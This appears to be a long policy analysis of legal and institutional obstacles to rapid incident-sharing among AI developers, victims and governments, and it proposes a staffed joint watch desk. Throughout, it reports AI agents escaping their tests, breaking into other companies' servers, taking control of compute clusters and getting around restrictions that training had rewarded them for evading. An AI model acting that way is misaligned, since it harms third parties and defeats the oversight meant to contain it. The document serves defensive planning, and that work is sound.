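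Such a shield is hard to find in CIPAC's own rules. In its answers to questions about the council, CISA (2024) said that CIPAC's meetings were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens such meetings to the public. CISA didn't mention immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law, and it warned that the public could still request CIPAC's records under freedom-of-information law. A former CISA official makes the same point about records in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* and calls the contrary belief a common misconception. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption for closed meetings. Industry may therefore have lost less legal protection than it thinks, but executives who feel exposed will still share less information.

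The loss of CIPAC should not delay a call during an attack, because its rules applied to meetings that sought joint advice for the government, not to those that only passed on information. The loss matters more for preparation, because developers, officials and likely victims need somewhere to agree who will call whom.

ANCHOR-CI could provide that place. It allows councils on threats that cross several sectors, and the former official suggests AI as a possible subject. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that cloud companies and data centre operators did not fit naturally into the old system, which followed 16 traditional sectors. But CISA now has to approve each council and its members, and the founding notice leaves many procedures to future bylaws. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the framework has to be renewed after two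 years.

### The 2015 Act

The main American protection for a company that shares details of an attack is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that if someone sues a company for sharing information in line with the Act, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The company also keeps its trade secret rights, and the information it sends to officials is exempt from release under freedom-of-information laws.

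The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are details needed to describe or identify a threat or a weakness, and "defensive measures" that detect or stop one. The company's purpose in sharing them must be to protect a computer system or its data. It must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. That could take time with a log as long as Hugging Face's, but the Act lets the company use software to check and doesn't require it to remove personal details it doesn't know are there.

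A company that shares information with the federal government is normally protected from lawsuits only if it starts with CISA's email address, web form or automated feed, which excludes a telephone call. Once the company has sent an indicator, the Act also protects further indicators that it passes on while discussing the first one with CISA or another agency. A Hugging Face duty engineer at 3 a.m. would therefore do best to email the attacker's network addresses and then phone. The guidance adds that reporting a crime to the police or FBI generally raises no liability problem. The Act also lets private companies share directly with each other, so Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI first.

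The definition of a cybersecurity threat covers an action on a computer system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security of a system or its data. It doesn't require a human attacker, so it seems to cover stray agents as well as criminals. It fits other AI incidents less well:

| What a company wants to share | Does the Act seem to cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent's network addresses and its route through a victim's servers | Yes; the guidance gives very similar examples |
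| How a thief broke in to copy a model's weights | Yes |
| Transcripts of an agent's reasoning | Only the parts needed to describe the threat |
| An agent that moved money with permissions its owner had given it | Doubtful, because its access was authorised |
| A rival training its own model on the outputs of another company's model ("distillation") | Doubtful if the rival only broke consumer terms of service, which the definition excludes |
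| A model's ability to help build a biological weapon | Probably not, because the danger isn't to a computer system |

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that existing legal definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation.

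The Act also offers less protection for sharing across borders. It covers sharing with American federal agencies and with "non-Federal entities", a term that excludes foreign powers and so presumably Britain's AISI and NCSC, which are both part of the British government. An American developer may still warn them, because sharing outside the Act isn't automatically illegal, but the developer would have to rely on other laws or a contract for protection. Nothing suggests that this stopped Anthropic from warning AISI in July, but a company lawyer called at the weekend might still want time to consider the legal risk.

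In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on Friday 11 December. Its original ten years ended in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse several times and renewed it for short periods. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked on 1 November for another ten years, arguing that AI lets attackers exploit weaknesses at machine speed. The House put a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate version has none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants a long-term renewal to include limits on what he regards as government interference with online speech.

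*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a temporary spending bill on 8 December that would extend the Act again. If Congress missed the deadline, the Act's protection would lapse at the start of a weekend.

The lapses may not have done much harm so far. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how companies share, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. AI developers and their victims are more likely than banks to be new to this kind of sharing, so the lapses may affect them more than the average organisation. A long renewal would help, but organisations could still choose not to share information or act on a warning, because the Act requires neither.

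### What competitors may tell each other

If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to every major developer, engineers at those companies might have wanted to discuss it with each other. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or dividing up markets, so company lawyers tend to be nervous about private conversations between competitors and could delay a call for hours.

Under existing law, antitrust is largely not an obstacle to companies sharing ordinary details of a cyberattack. The 2015 Act exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they share indicators or defensive measures with each other, or help each other prevent, investigate or stop a cyber threat. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement doesn't bind courts, but it would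 still reassure companies if the Act lapsed. Rival antivirus companies worked together against the Conficker worm years before the statement or the Act existed.

Competitors have less clear guidance on what they may agree to do about their own models. Suppose one developer's agents escape through a flaw in a widely used testing tool, and the others agree to suspend similar tests for a night. That looks like the kind of help in stopping a threat that the Act exempts. If they agreed to delay new models for three months, a lawyer could reasonably ask whether they were restricting competition. The 2014 statement is about exchanging threat information, so it doesn't cover such an agreement.

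In 2000, the Justice Department's antitrust division reviewed a proposed programme for sharing cybersecurity information, and the 2014 statement reaffirmed its conclusions. The organisers of a joint watch could ask for a similar advance review and list what people on a call may discuss. The list would include technical traces and requests to stop an agent, but not prices or release plans. The Frontier Model Forum has already designed its own agreement around antitrust law, though only for its members.

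### The fear of investigation

A developer that says "the agent is ours" may be providing evidence against itself. Several investigations followed OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced one on 24 August, and the state sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, writes that California wants more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, and also mentions reports of a federal investigation of several developers. Delaware had served a subpoena by early November, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion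 to a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

The European Commission may also investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both disclosed break-ins by their agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether developers have committed a crime. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that the public reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But under the main American hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once ran a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not expect to bring a charge under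 current law. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI lawyer, thinks a company will find it harder to plead ignorance after several such incidents.

If Kajunju is right, each incident a developer admits could make its next one look more deliberate. Its lawyers would then have a reason to check every word of an alert, including one to a victim whose servers are still under attack. The 2015 Act wouldn't solve this, because it can protect the developer from a lawsuit over sharing the information but not from one over the break-in. It also bars governments from using the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activity, but that may not help a developer whose activity may have been unlawful.

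So far, investigations don't seem to have stopped companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published its technical report in the same week as Alabama's subpoena, although the contents were damaging. The company admitted that staff had missed warnings. According to Axios, it also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, because models sometimes earned rewards for getting around their restrictions. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had probably written most of its report before the subpoena arrived, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they kept quiet. Public reports are also a poor guide to how a company would behave on a call at night, because its lawyers have weeks to prepare them.

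The case for the investigations is strong. OpenAI took a week to add the four other services to its public account of the attack, and a company under no pressure might never have done so. An attorney general can demand OpenAI's internal documents, and Axios reports that other states have asked the company to preserve them. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, makes a related argument against a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. EPIC says AI is finding new vulnerabilities at an alarming rate, which makes this a dangerous time to weaken enforcement.

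Legislators could meet both concerns with a narrower protection, which would stop anyone from using an urgent alert as evidence against the company that sent it but leave the logs and the company's conduct open to investigation. Investigators would lose very little, because the same facts would still be in the logs. The company would have to keep those logs, and the protection should not cover alerts the company knew were false. This would make it safer for the company to send an alert, but it wouldn't remove the fear of what investigators might find afterwards.

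### When a warning starts a deadline

The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that voluntary sharing will create a legal duty to report. It argues that companies will rationally limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting requirements.

Reporting deadlines could discourage developers from sharing information quickly. Under the EU's code of practice, the time limit for reporting a serious incident starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If Hugging Face had reached OpenAI on 13 July and the two had matched their evidence, that call could have started the time limit. A cautious developer might tell its engineers not to confirm anything until a lawyer had joined the call, or might prefer not to receive such calls at all.

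The Forum gives no example of a company that withheld information for this reason, and its members would benefit from fewer reporting duties. The concern also seems overstated for American state laws, because they cover so few incidents that a call like Hugging Face's would rarely trigger them. If an incident is serious enough for the law to require a report, it shouldn't matter how the developer heard about it.

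The concern is more reasonable for near-misses and early suspicions, which a watch needs to hear about even though most won't turn into incidents. A law could state that taking part in a watch, or receiving a question from one, doesn't by itself count as knowledge of an incident. It could also let the alert serve as the first stage of the formal report, so nobody has to fill in a second form during the worst hours of an incident.

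### Secrets on both sides

A developer may not want to name the model behind an attack. In July, fully explaining the purpose and capabilities of OpenAI's unreleased research model would have revealed something about future products. This is a practical concern because Hugging Face's platform hosts models from OpenAI's competitors.

At first, the victim needs very little confidential information from the developer. The developer can confirm that the agent is theirs, that they have stopped it, and which credentials it took, without revealing how they built the model. If the developer can't stop the agent, responders need to know more, particularly how it hides and what it does when someone blocks it. The two sides could agree on a standard first message and limit further details to a few named people.

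The 2015 Act and the federal Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme already give some protection to secrets that a company sends to the government. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* defines critical infrastructure information to include non-public records about attacks on critical infrastructure or "protected systems". The programme would suit a power company under attack better than an AI developer whose agent had escaped, because the developer's own network may not count as critical infrastructure.

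Secrecy rules can also keep governments from sharing information with developers. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign state is using a stolen model, but it can't give classified details to an engineer who lacks a security clearance. This may partly explain why the Conficker volunteers received so little information from officials. Developers can get clearances for some staff, but those staff also need to be on the night rota and able to reach a secure line or room.

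The agency can often share information faster by removing the secret part. An engineer can block a network address without knowing how the agency found it. American officials did something similar with their encryption warning in late 2026. This works when the required action is simple, but less well when a developer has to halt a popular model and wants to see the evidence first.

Some details are dangerous to share because other attackers could use them. If an alert about the Artifactory flaw had circulated widely in July, for example, criminals could have learned to exploit it before JFrog had a fix. The safety filters that blocked Hugging Face's requests for analysis reflected a similar fear. Responders can send the addresses to everyone and the details of the flaw only to the company that can fix it, with a Traffic Light Protocol label on each. They should decide who gets what before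 an incident, because a duty officer who has to work it out alone at night will probably send too little.

### Whose side is the institute on?

A developer that tells CAISSI about a stray agent has to consider what other officials might do with the information. AI institutes seem well suited to be go-betweens because they know the models and the people who built them, but they also test those models and advise governments that can act against developers. The US government did so in June 2026, when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

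AISI and CAISI don't regulate companies, but that alone doesn't determine what information they may pass on to other parts of government. AISI is part of a policy department, and CAISI works with the NSA and other agencies through its testing taskforce. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, regulates the companies that might call it for help.

Safety institutes have their own reasons to withhold information. Developers give AISI and CAISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so an institute that passes one company's secret to a victim or a rival may lose access to the next model. An institute can also be the source of an incident, as AISI was in July. If AISI ran the desk that received complaints about stray agents, it would sometimes have to investigate its own staff.

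CISA has more experience of protecting the information it receives, but its relationships have suffered too. CyberScoop reports that many infrastructure operators lost access to federal threat intelligence and support after CIPAC closed, and that they felt abandoned. Daniel also says that CISA has issued fewer alerts over the past year because of cuts to its staff and budget. Developers have less reason to send information to an agency that gives little in return.

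Any of these bodies would benefit from written rules on who can see an alert, when staff must pass it to a regulator or the police, and whether the people on the desk may also test the caller's models. Staff could then tell callers the rules before asking for details. This might put some developers off, but breaking a vague promise of confidentiality even once would do more damage.

### Which barriers can be removed

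Congress could address the obstacles that come from the wording of the law. It could renew the 2015 Act for long enough that people don't have to check whether it is still in force before calling, and extend it to cover AI incidents that aren't cyberattacks and warnings to allied governments' institutes. It would also take legislation to protect the first alert from use as evidence and to ensure that a warning doesn't automatically start a reporting deadline. Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, is expected to chair the responsible Senate committee from January 2027, which improves the chances of at least a long renewal.

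Agreements and practice could remove more of these obstacles than new laws could, and sooner. Developers don't need a new law to settle the wording of a first message, get clearances for night staff, or have their lawyers approve in advance what an engineer may confirm overnight without asking anyone. An exercise would show whether engineers trust that approval enough to use it.

A conflict of interest remains, because the company best able to stop a stray agent may also be the one that victims will sue and regulators will investigate. The company's first admission of a problem can be made less risky, but it would still have something to lose from an investigation that the public would still need. Intelligence agencies will also keep some of their evidence secret, so a developer may sometimes have to halt a model without seeing all the reasons for it.

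## What designs for a joint watch have been proposed, and would they work?

Some developers want faster ways to reach each other and the government. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told American lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about AI threats, Axios reported. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several institutions that could run such channels. Most of these proposals focus on dangerous capabilities, spies or attacks on AI companies, and pay less attention to incidents such as an AI agent misbehaving at a weekend.

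### A clearinghouse and a duty to report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design based on the way security researchers handle software flaws. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, would tell a coordinator inside the US government when they discover that a model can do something dangerous. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare for the danger. Congress would choose the coordinator, and either Congress or the president would name a lead agency for each group of defenders.

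This gives defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. The design suits a capability discovered in testing, but in July the agents were already using theirs on other people's servers. Two parts of the design would still help a watch. The coordinator would know which agency handles which kind of danger, and developers would write response plans and get to know the defenders beforehand. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, now does a similar job for software flaws.

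Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would make reporting compulsory. The proposal has three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no serious threat. One claim in it might be that the model can't help a technical user without security expertise to find and exploit flaws. Any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident.
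2. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if it is needed.
3. The agency investigates, with access to the model and the developer's documents. It can then require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it finds.

Ortega modelled these phases on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Ortega's definition of an incident clearly improves on California's, because it includes near-misses and doesn't require an injury. But it depends on what the developer chose to claim, so a developer that made few claims would have few incidents to report.

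Ortega's regime also applies only to models that the public can use, but most of the July attack came from research models that OpenAI hadn't released. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use internally, and after July those cases look more urgent than the ones for public models.

### A centre for classified warnings

On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, Hersman (2026) argued for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Hersman, a former Pentagon official who worked on countering weapons of mass destruction, was responding to the government's decision in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Hersman calls that episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

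The centre would let intelligence agencies and frontier developers exchange classified information. Developers would send it suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and findings about what their models can do, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users. The agencies would share what they know about people trying to misuse AI. Hersman models the centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, which has its own legal authorities, secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

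Hersman also wants firewalls that stop officials from using the shared data to punish a company. These would make developers less afraid to call, but if they covered everything a company sent in, a developer might stop investigators from using damaging evidence simply by sharing it. Protecting only the alert would avoid that problem.

The centre would start with biological threats, because Hersman thinks channels for cyber threats are already more developed, so Hugging Face would have had little use for it. Hersman expects only a few of the developers' staff, all American citizens, to get clearances, which would make a night rota hard to fill. The centre would be more useful if an intelligence agency learned that a foreign state was running a stolen model. The centre could then send the developer a "tear line" version of the agency's report, which leaves out the most secret parts so that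 more people can read it.

### CISA as the host

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the US government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. CISA already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the status brings help with incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free.

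This proposal uses a host that already has staff on duty at night. It would also give CISA a standing relationship with the developers, which its duty officer would need when asking a developer to search its logs. But the proposal is mainly meant to protect AI companies and their data centres from attack, and in July the agents of AI companies were the attackers. CISA would also need to take complaints about AI companies, in addition to complaints from them.

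Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that frontier models will probably count as critical infrastructure one day, and predicted a turf war over who leads on AI security. CISA would enter it in a weak position because, as Geller reported, the White House left the agency out of the AI task force.

*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Hugging Face attack exposed deep flaws in both the developers' security and regulators' oversight of AI. Naming a lead agency would address only part of the oversight problem.

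OpenAI's 21 October plan, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls on the industry to improve monitoring and incident response using lessons from recent incidents.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this plan, because it sells AI to security teams and is urging governments to put advanced AI into defenders' hands. It also presents the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger standards "across the industry", which spreads responsibility for a failure on OpenAI's own network. But Anthropic and AISI had similar failures, so the problem goes beyond one company. The duties on hosting companies could be valuable to a watch, because the host may be the only party able to stop an open-weight model.

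The table compares the four proposals that centre on a particular institution or agency.

| | O’Brien and colleagues | Ortega | Hersman | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A coordinator in the US government | A government agency | Left open | CISA |
| Members | Developers, researchers, defender agencies | Frontier developers and the agency | Frontier developers, intelligence agencies, CAISI | Developers, data centres, chip and hosting companies |
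| Hours | Early reports, before the public knows | Notice within 24 hours | No duty hours given | CISA's existing 24-hour desk |
| Trigger | Evidence of a dangerous capability | An event that weakens the developer's safety argument | Signs of misuse, foreign targeting or a new capability | Cyber threats to the sector |
| Power to compel | Stronger duties to report | Duty to notify, access for investigators, compulsory fixes | None; relies on mutual benefit | Mainly services, not orders |
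| Cost | New money for the American AI institute | Mostly on developers of the riskiest models | Companies and government share staff and costs | Government services, often free to companies |

Only Ortega's proposal would give an agency much power over developers, and most of that power applies after the incident. None of the four proposals is mainly about what Hugging Face needed, which was someone awake who could ask every developer the same question. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because its ten voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties (the eighth) and notifying the government (the ninth). A joint desk could let a developer do both with one call.

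### Why a cheap desk goes unfunded

Staffing a desk around the clock takes five or six people. If each cost $250,000 a year, six would cost $1.5 million a year, before paying for on-call specialists. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the Log4j flaw, which is about three years of work for six people.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why such arrangements still struggle to find backers. Everyone benefits when an incident ends early, including those who contributed nothing to stopping it. But only a few have to keep people on standby, slow down their work or restrict a product, so each company would prefer to leave this to others. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a developer that hasn't committed to a response keeps more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

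The second reason probably matters more for a watch. A frontier developer can easily afford a few salaries, but promising to halt a popular model on an outsider's evidence could cost it far more. Still, developers have selfish reasons to join. In July, an early call from Hugging Face could have spared OpenAI some of the damage to its own network.

Mengesha looks to other fields for remedies. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people in different countries can interpret an event without arguing about terms. The International Health Regulations require governments to report signs of an outbreak within a set time, even while the facts are still uncertain. Each American infrastructure sector has a lead agency that regularly brings companies together. These fields had decades to build trust, and their emergencies are easier to classify than an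 AI agent's partial escape.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a set of imagined crises, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would then look for gaps. For example, a developer might plan to halt an agent only after CISA confirms an attack, while CISA plans to confirm the attack only after the developer identifies the agent. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave each side waiting for the other.

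To make the plans credible, a company could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Good plans could also help a company win government contracts. Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. The NHS's written plan helped little during WannaCry because nobody had tested it locally.

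Another objection is that a voluntary scheme can't force anyone to comply. Mengesha replies that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later, because even a few willing members learn what to expect from each other. That argument is reasonable for planning but less reassuring during an incident, when the organisation that isn't taking part may be the one whose agent has escaped.

### What the planning study found

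The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support for investing in coordination first, even though containing the AI system stopped more crises than coordination did. The researchers asked which capabilities would be useful across many different crises, rather than predicting which crisis is most likely.

The researchers collected scenarios of four types: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. Within each type they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then put three questions about each capability in each scenario:

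- Does it meet a need that the scenario creates?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also scored how much the capability would change the outcome and how much it would harm others, each on a three-point scale. A capability counted as "no-regret" in a scenario if it was relevant, at least moderately effective and not too harmful.

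Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries led the no-regret ranking and stayed near the top under almost every other rule the researchers tried. The researchers judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated would usually require governments to prepare in advance. They recommend that governments take two inexpensive steps now, naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts they already have with developers, suppliers and allied regulators.

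The ranking is still weak evidence. The 13 rated capabilities account for at most 364 of the full grid's 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, and none had more than two ratings. "Mobilising institutions" is also broad enough to help a little in almost any emergency, so a rule that rewards moderate help everywhere was likely to favour it. The study supports choosing a lead institution in advance, but provides little evidence on whether that institution should have someone on duty overnight.

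### When to alert other countries

A desk also needs to know which cases to send abroad. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight criteria, which the person handling a case works through in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the copying of a model's weights to somewhere unauthorised, or a developer losing control? If so, escalate at once, without waiting for proof of harm.
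4. Should it be judged alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Does stopping its spread require help from other countries?
7. Will any irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near-miss, did it reveal a risk that others still face?

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had seized a server, so they could have answered yes to the third question. Hugging Face couldn't have answered that question on 13 July, because it didn't know whose agent was involved or whether someone was directing the agent. It would have had to continue to the sixth question, where the possibility that the model was foreign was a good reason to seek help abroad.

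Gomez and Machado warn that a trigger works only if the person applying it can see the relevant facts, and different organisations hold different facts. They also criticise rules that wait for confirmed harm, rules that look at one event at a time, and legal tests that nobody can apply under pressure. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and each looked minor by itself. If someone reports near-misses to a desk that records them, the desk would be more likely to notice the pattern.

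### The Hugging Face weekend with a joint watch

Suppose a joint watch had existed in July, with a staffed desk at CISA and tested paging links to every major developer. The desk takes half an hour to assess Hugging Face's call and send the attacker's traces to the developers. OpenAI needs six hours to find a match in its logs and, as on 19 July, another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

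The third column below assumes that Hugging Face notices the attack on Monday, as it apparently did, and calls the desk at 15:00. The last column adds the paging system that Hugging Face has now, so an alarm wakes a responder when the agents first run a command on a production server, at 16:07 on Saturday. The responder calls the desk at 17:00 and cuts the agents off an hour later. All times are in UTC.

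| | What happened | Joint watch | Joint watch and weekend paging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Monday 13 July, about 14:40 | No change | Saturday 11 July, 18:00 |
| Developers get the traces | No direct alert; public post on 16 July | Monday 13 July, 15:30 | Saturday 11 July, 17:30 |
| The companies match their evidence | Monday 20 July | Monday 13 July, 21:30 | Saturday 11 July, 23:30 |
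| OpenAI begins to stop the runs | Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | Tuesday 14 July, 03:00 | Sunday 12 July, 05:00 |

With the watch alone, OpenAI would have begun to stop its agents about 135 hours earlier, probably before they gained control of a cluster on its research network. Hugging Face would have learned within hours, instead of a week, who had attacked it. But the watch would not have shortened the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were already out when the call was made.

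Weekend paging would have ended the break-in about 45 hours sooner. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command to control of several clusters, so cutting them off after two hours would probably have kept most of those machines out of their control. Hugging Face could have done this without calling anyone. The earlier call would have let OpenAI act another 46 hours sooner, or about 181 hours sooner in total.

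Neither arrangement could have shortened the first 88 hours, from the agents' return to the internet at 00:06 on 8 July to the alarm on Saturday afternoon. OpenAI hadn't detected that its agents were loose, so it had nothing to report to a desk. Only better monitoring at OpenAI, or an earlier alarm at one of the agents' targets, could have shortened that period.

The six hours allowed for a match may also be too short. The agents launched their attack from an outside server, so the network addresses that Hugging Face saw may not have pointed to OpenAI. The match on 20 July relied on other clues, such as the name of an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face may not have noticed these a week earlier. If the match had taken three days, the watch alone would have saved about 69 hours instead of 135. OpenAI's on-call staff might also have decided, as they did in June, that the agents were just doing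 their test, though that would have been harder with a victim on the call.

A watch might have helped more later in the month if its rules had required Anthropic to share its 24 July findings with everyone testing Mythos 5. AISI could then have acted before its own agents went out of bounds the next day, and nobody would have needed to search logs.

### Objections to a joint watch

National cyber agencies already answer calls at night, which is a good argument against building a new centre that might duplicate their work. AI specialists on call and tested phone numbers for the developers would give CISA most of what the replay needed. The FBI is also trying to speed up its part through Countershift, a programme that its director, Kash Patel, promoted on 1 December. It aims to get reports of intrusions to people who can respond immediately (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic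 offensive frameworks*). The existing agencies could do the job, but someone has to assign it to them and the developers have to agree to answer.

False alarms are a more serious problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the definition of a dangerous capability is vague, companies will report too much to avoid liability and could overwhelm the people who read the reports. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

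The volume of alerts greatly affects how often a desk would page specialists for false alarms. Suppose a desk gets 2,000 alerts a year, of which ten are real, and uses a filter that passes nine of the real ones and 5% of the others. It would page a specialist about twice a week, and one page in 12 would be real. With 20,000 alerts and the same ten real cases, it would page a specialist about 19 times a week, and fewer than one page in 100 would be real, so specialists would soon stop hurrying to answer.

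It would help to have a narrow trigger, such as an agent touching someone else's system, and to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A doubtful alert could lead to a log search, which takes someone at the developer an hour or two, while a request to halt a model would need much stronger evidence.

A shared centre could also attract spies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. A centre like Hersman's would be an especially tempting target, because it would hold intelligence reports and classified tests of frontier models. Mengesha's registry would be another, because its plans would show an attacker how defenders intend to respond, though Mengesha would let only the relevant organisations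 see them.

An emergency desk can manage with much less: telephone numbers, network addresses and short messages. It can delete most of the messages when a case closes. Someone who stole the contact list could still impersonate a member and demand a shutdown, so engineers should call back on a known number before they act.

People may also be too slow to stop some attacks. CISA's alert of 30 November, which Zurier summarises, warns that AI attack tools let intruders work faster and pursue more targets by more routes. An attack that finished in ten minutes would be over before a specialist had logged in, so developers and victims need automatic blocks for such cases. But the agents were inside Hugging Face for two days and active on OpenAI's network for much longer, so even an engineer who took an hour to respond could have prevented a lot of damage. Software also can't settle whether one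 company should halt its model on another company's evidence, unless the two have agreed on the conditions beforehand.

CISA's alert also says that the tools use familiar techniques against familiar flaws. This supports the sceptics who think ordinary security can handle the problem. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Martin objects that the warning doesn't explain how the swarm would work or escape law enforcement.

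The sceptics are right that prevention should come first. Closing the internet connection in Anthropic's tests, or replacing the victims' weak passwords, would have been cheaper than any watch. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all employ skilled security staff, and each discovered in the same month that its controls had failed. Preparing for an incident is also part of ordinary security, so a joint watch is compatible with Hartman's advice.

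Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need specialised machines that exist only in data centres. If he is right, this favours a joint watch, because its staff could get the models switched off by phone and would have only a short list of people to call. The list would be longer for open-weight models.
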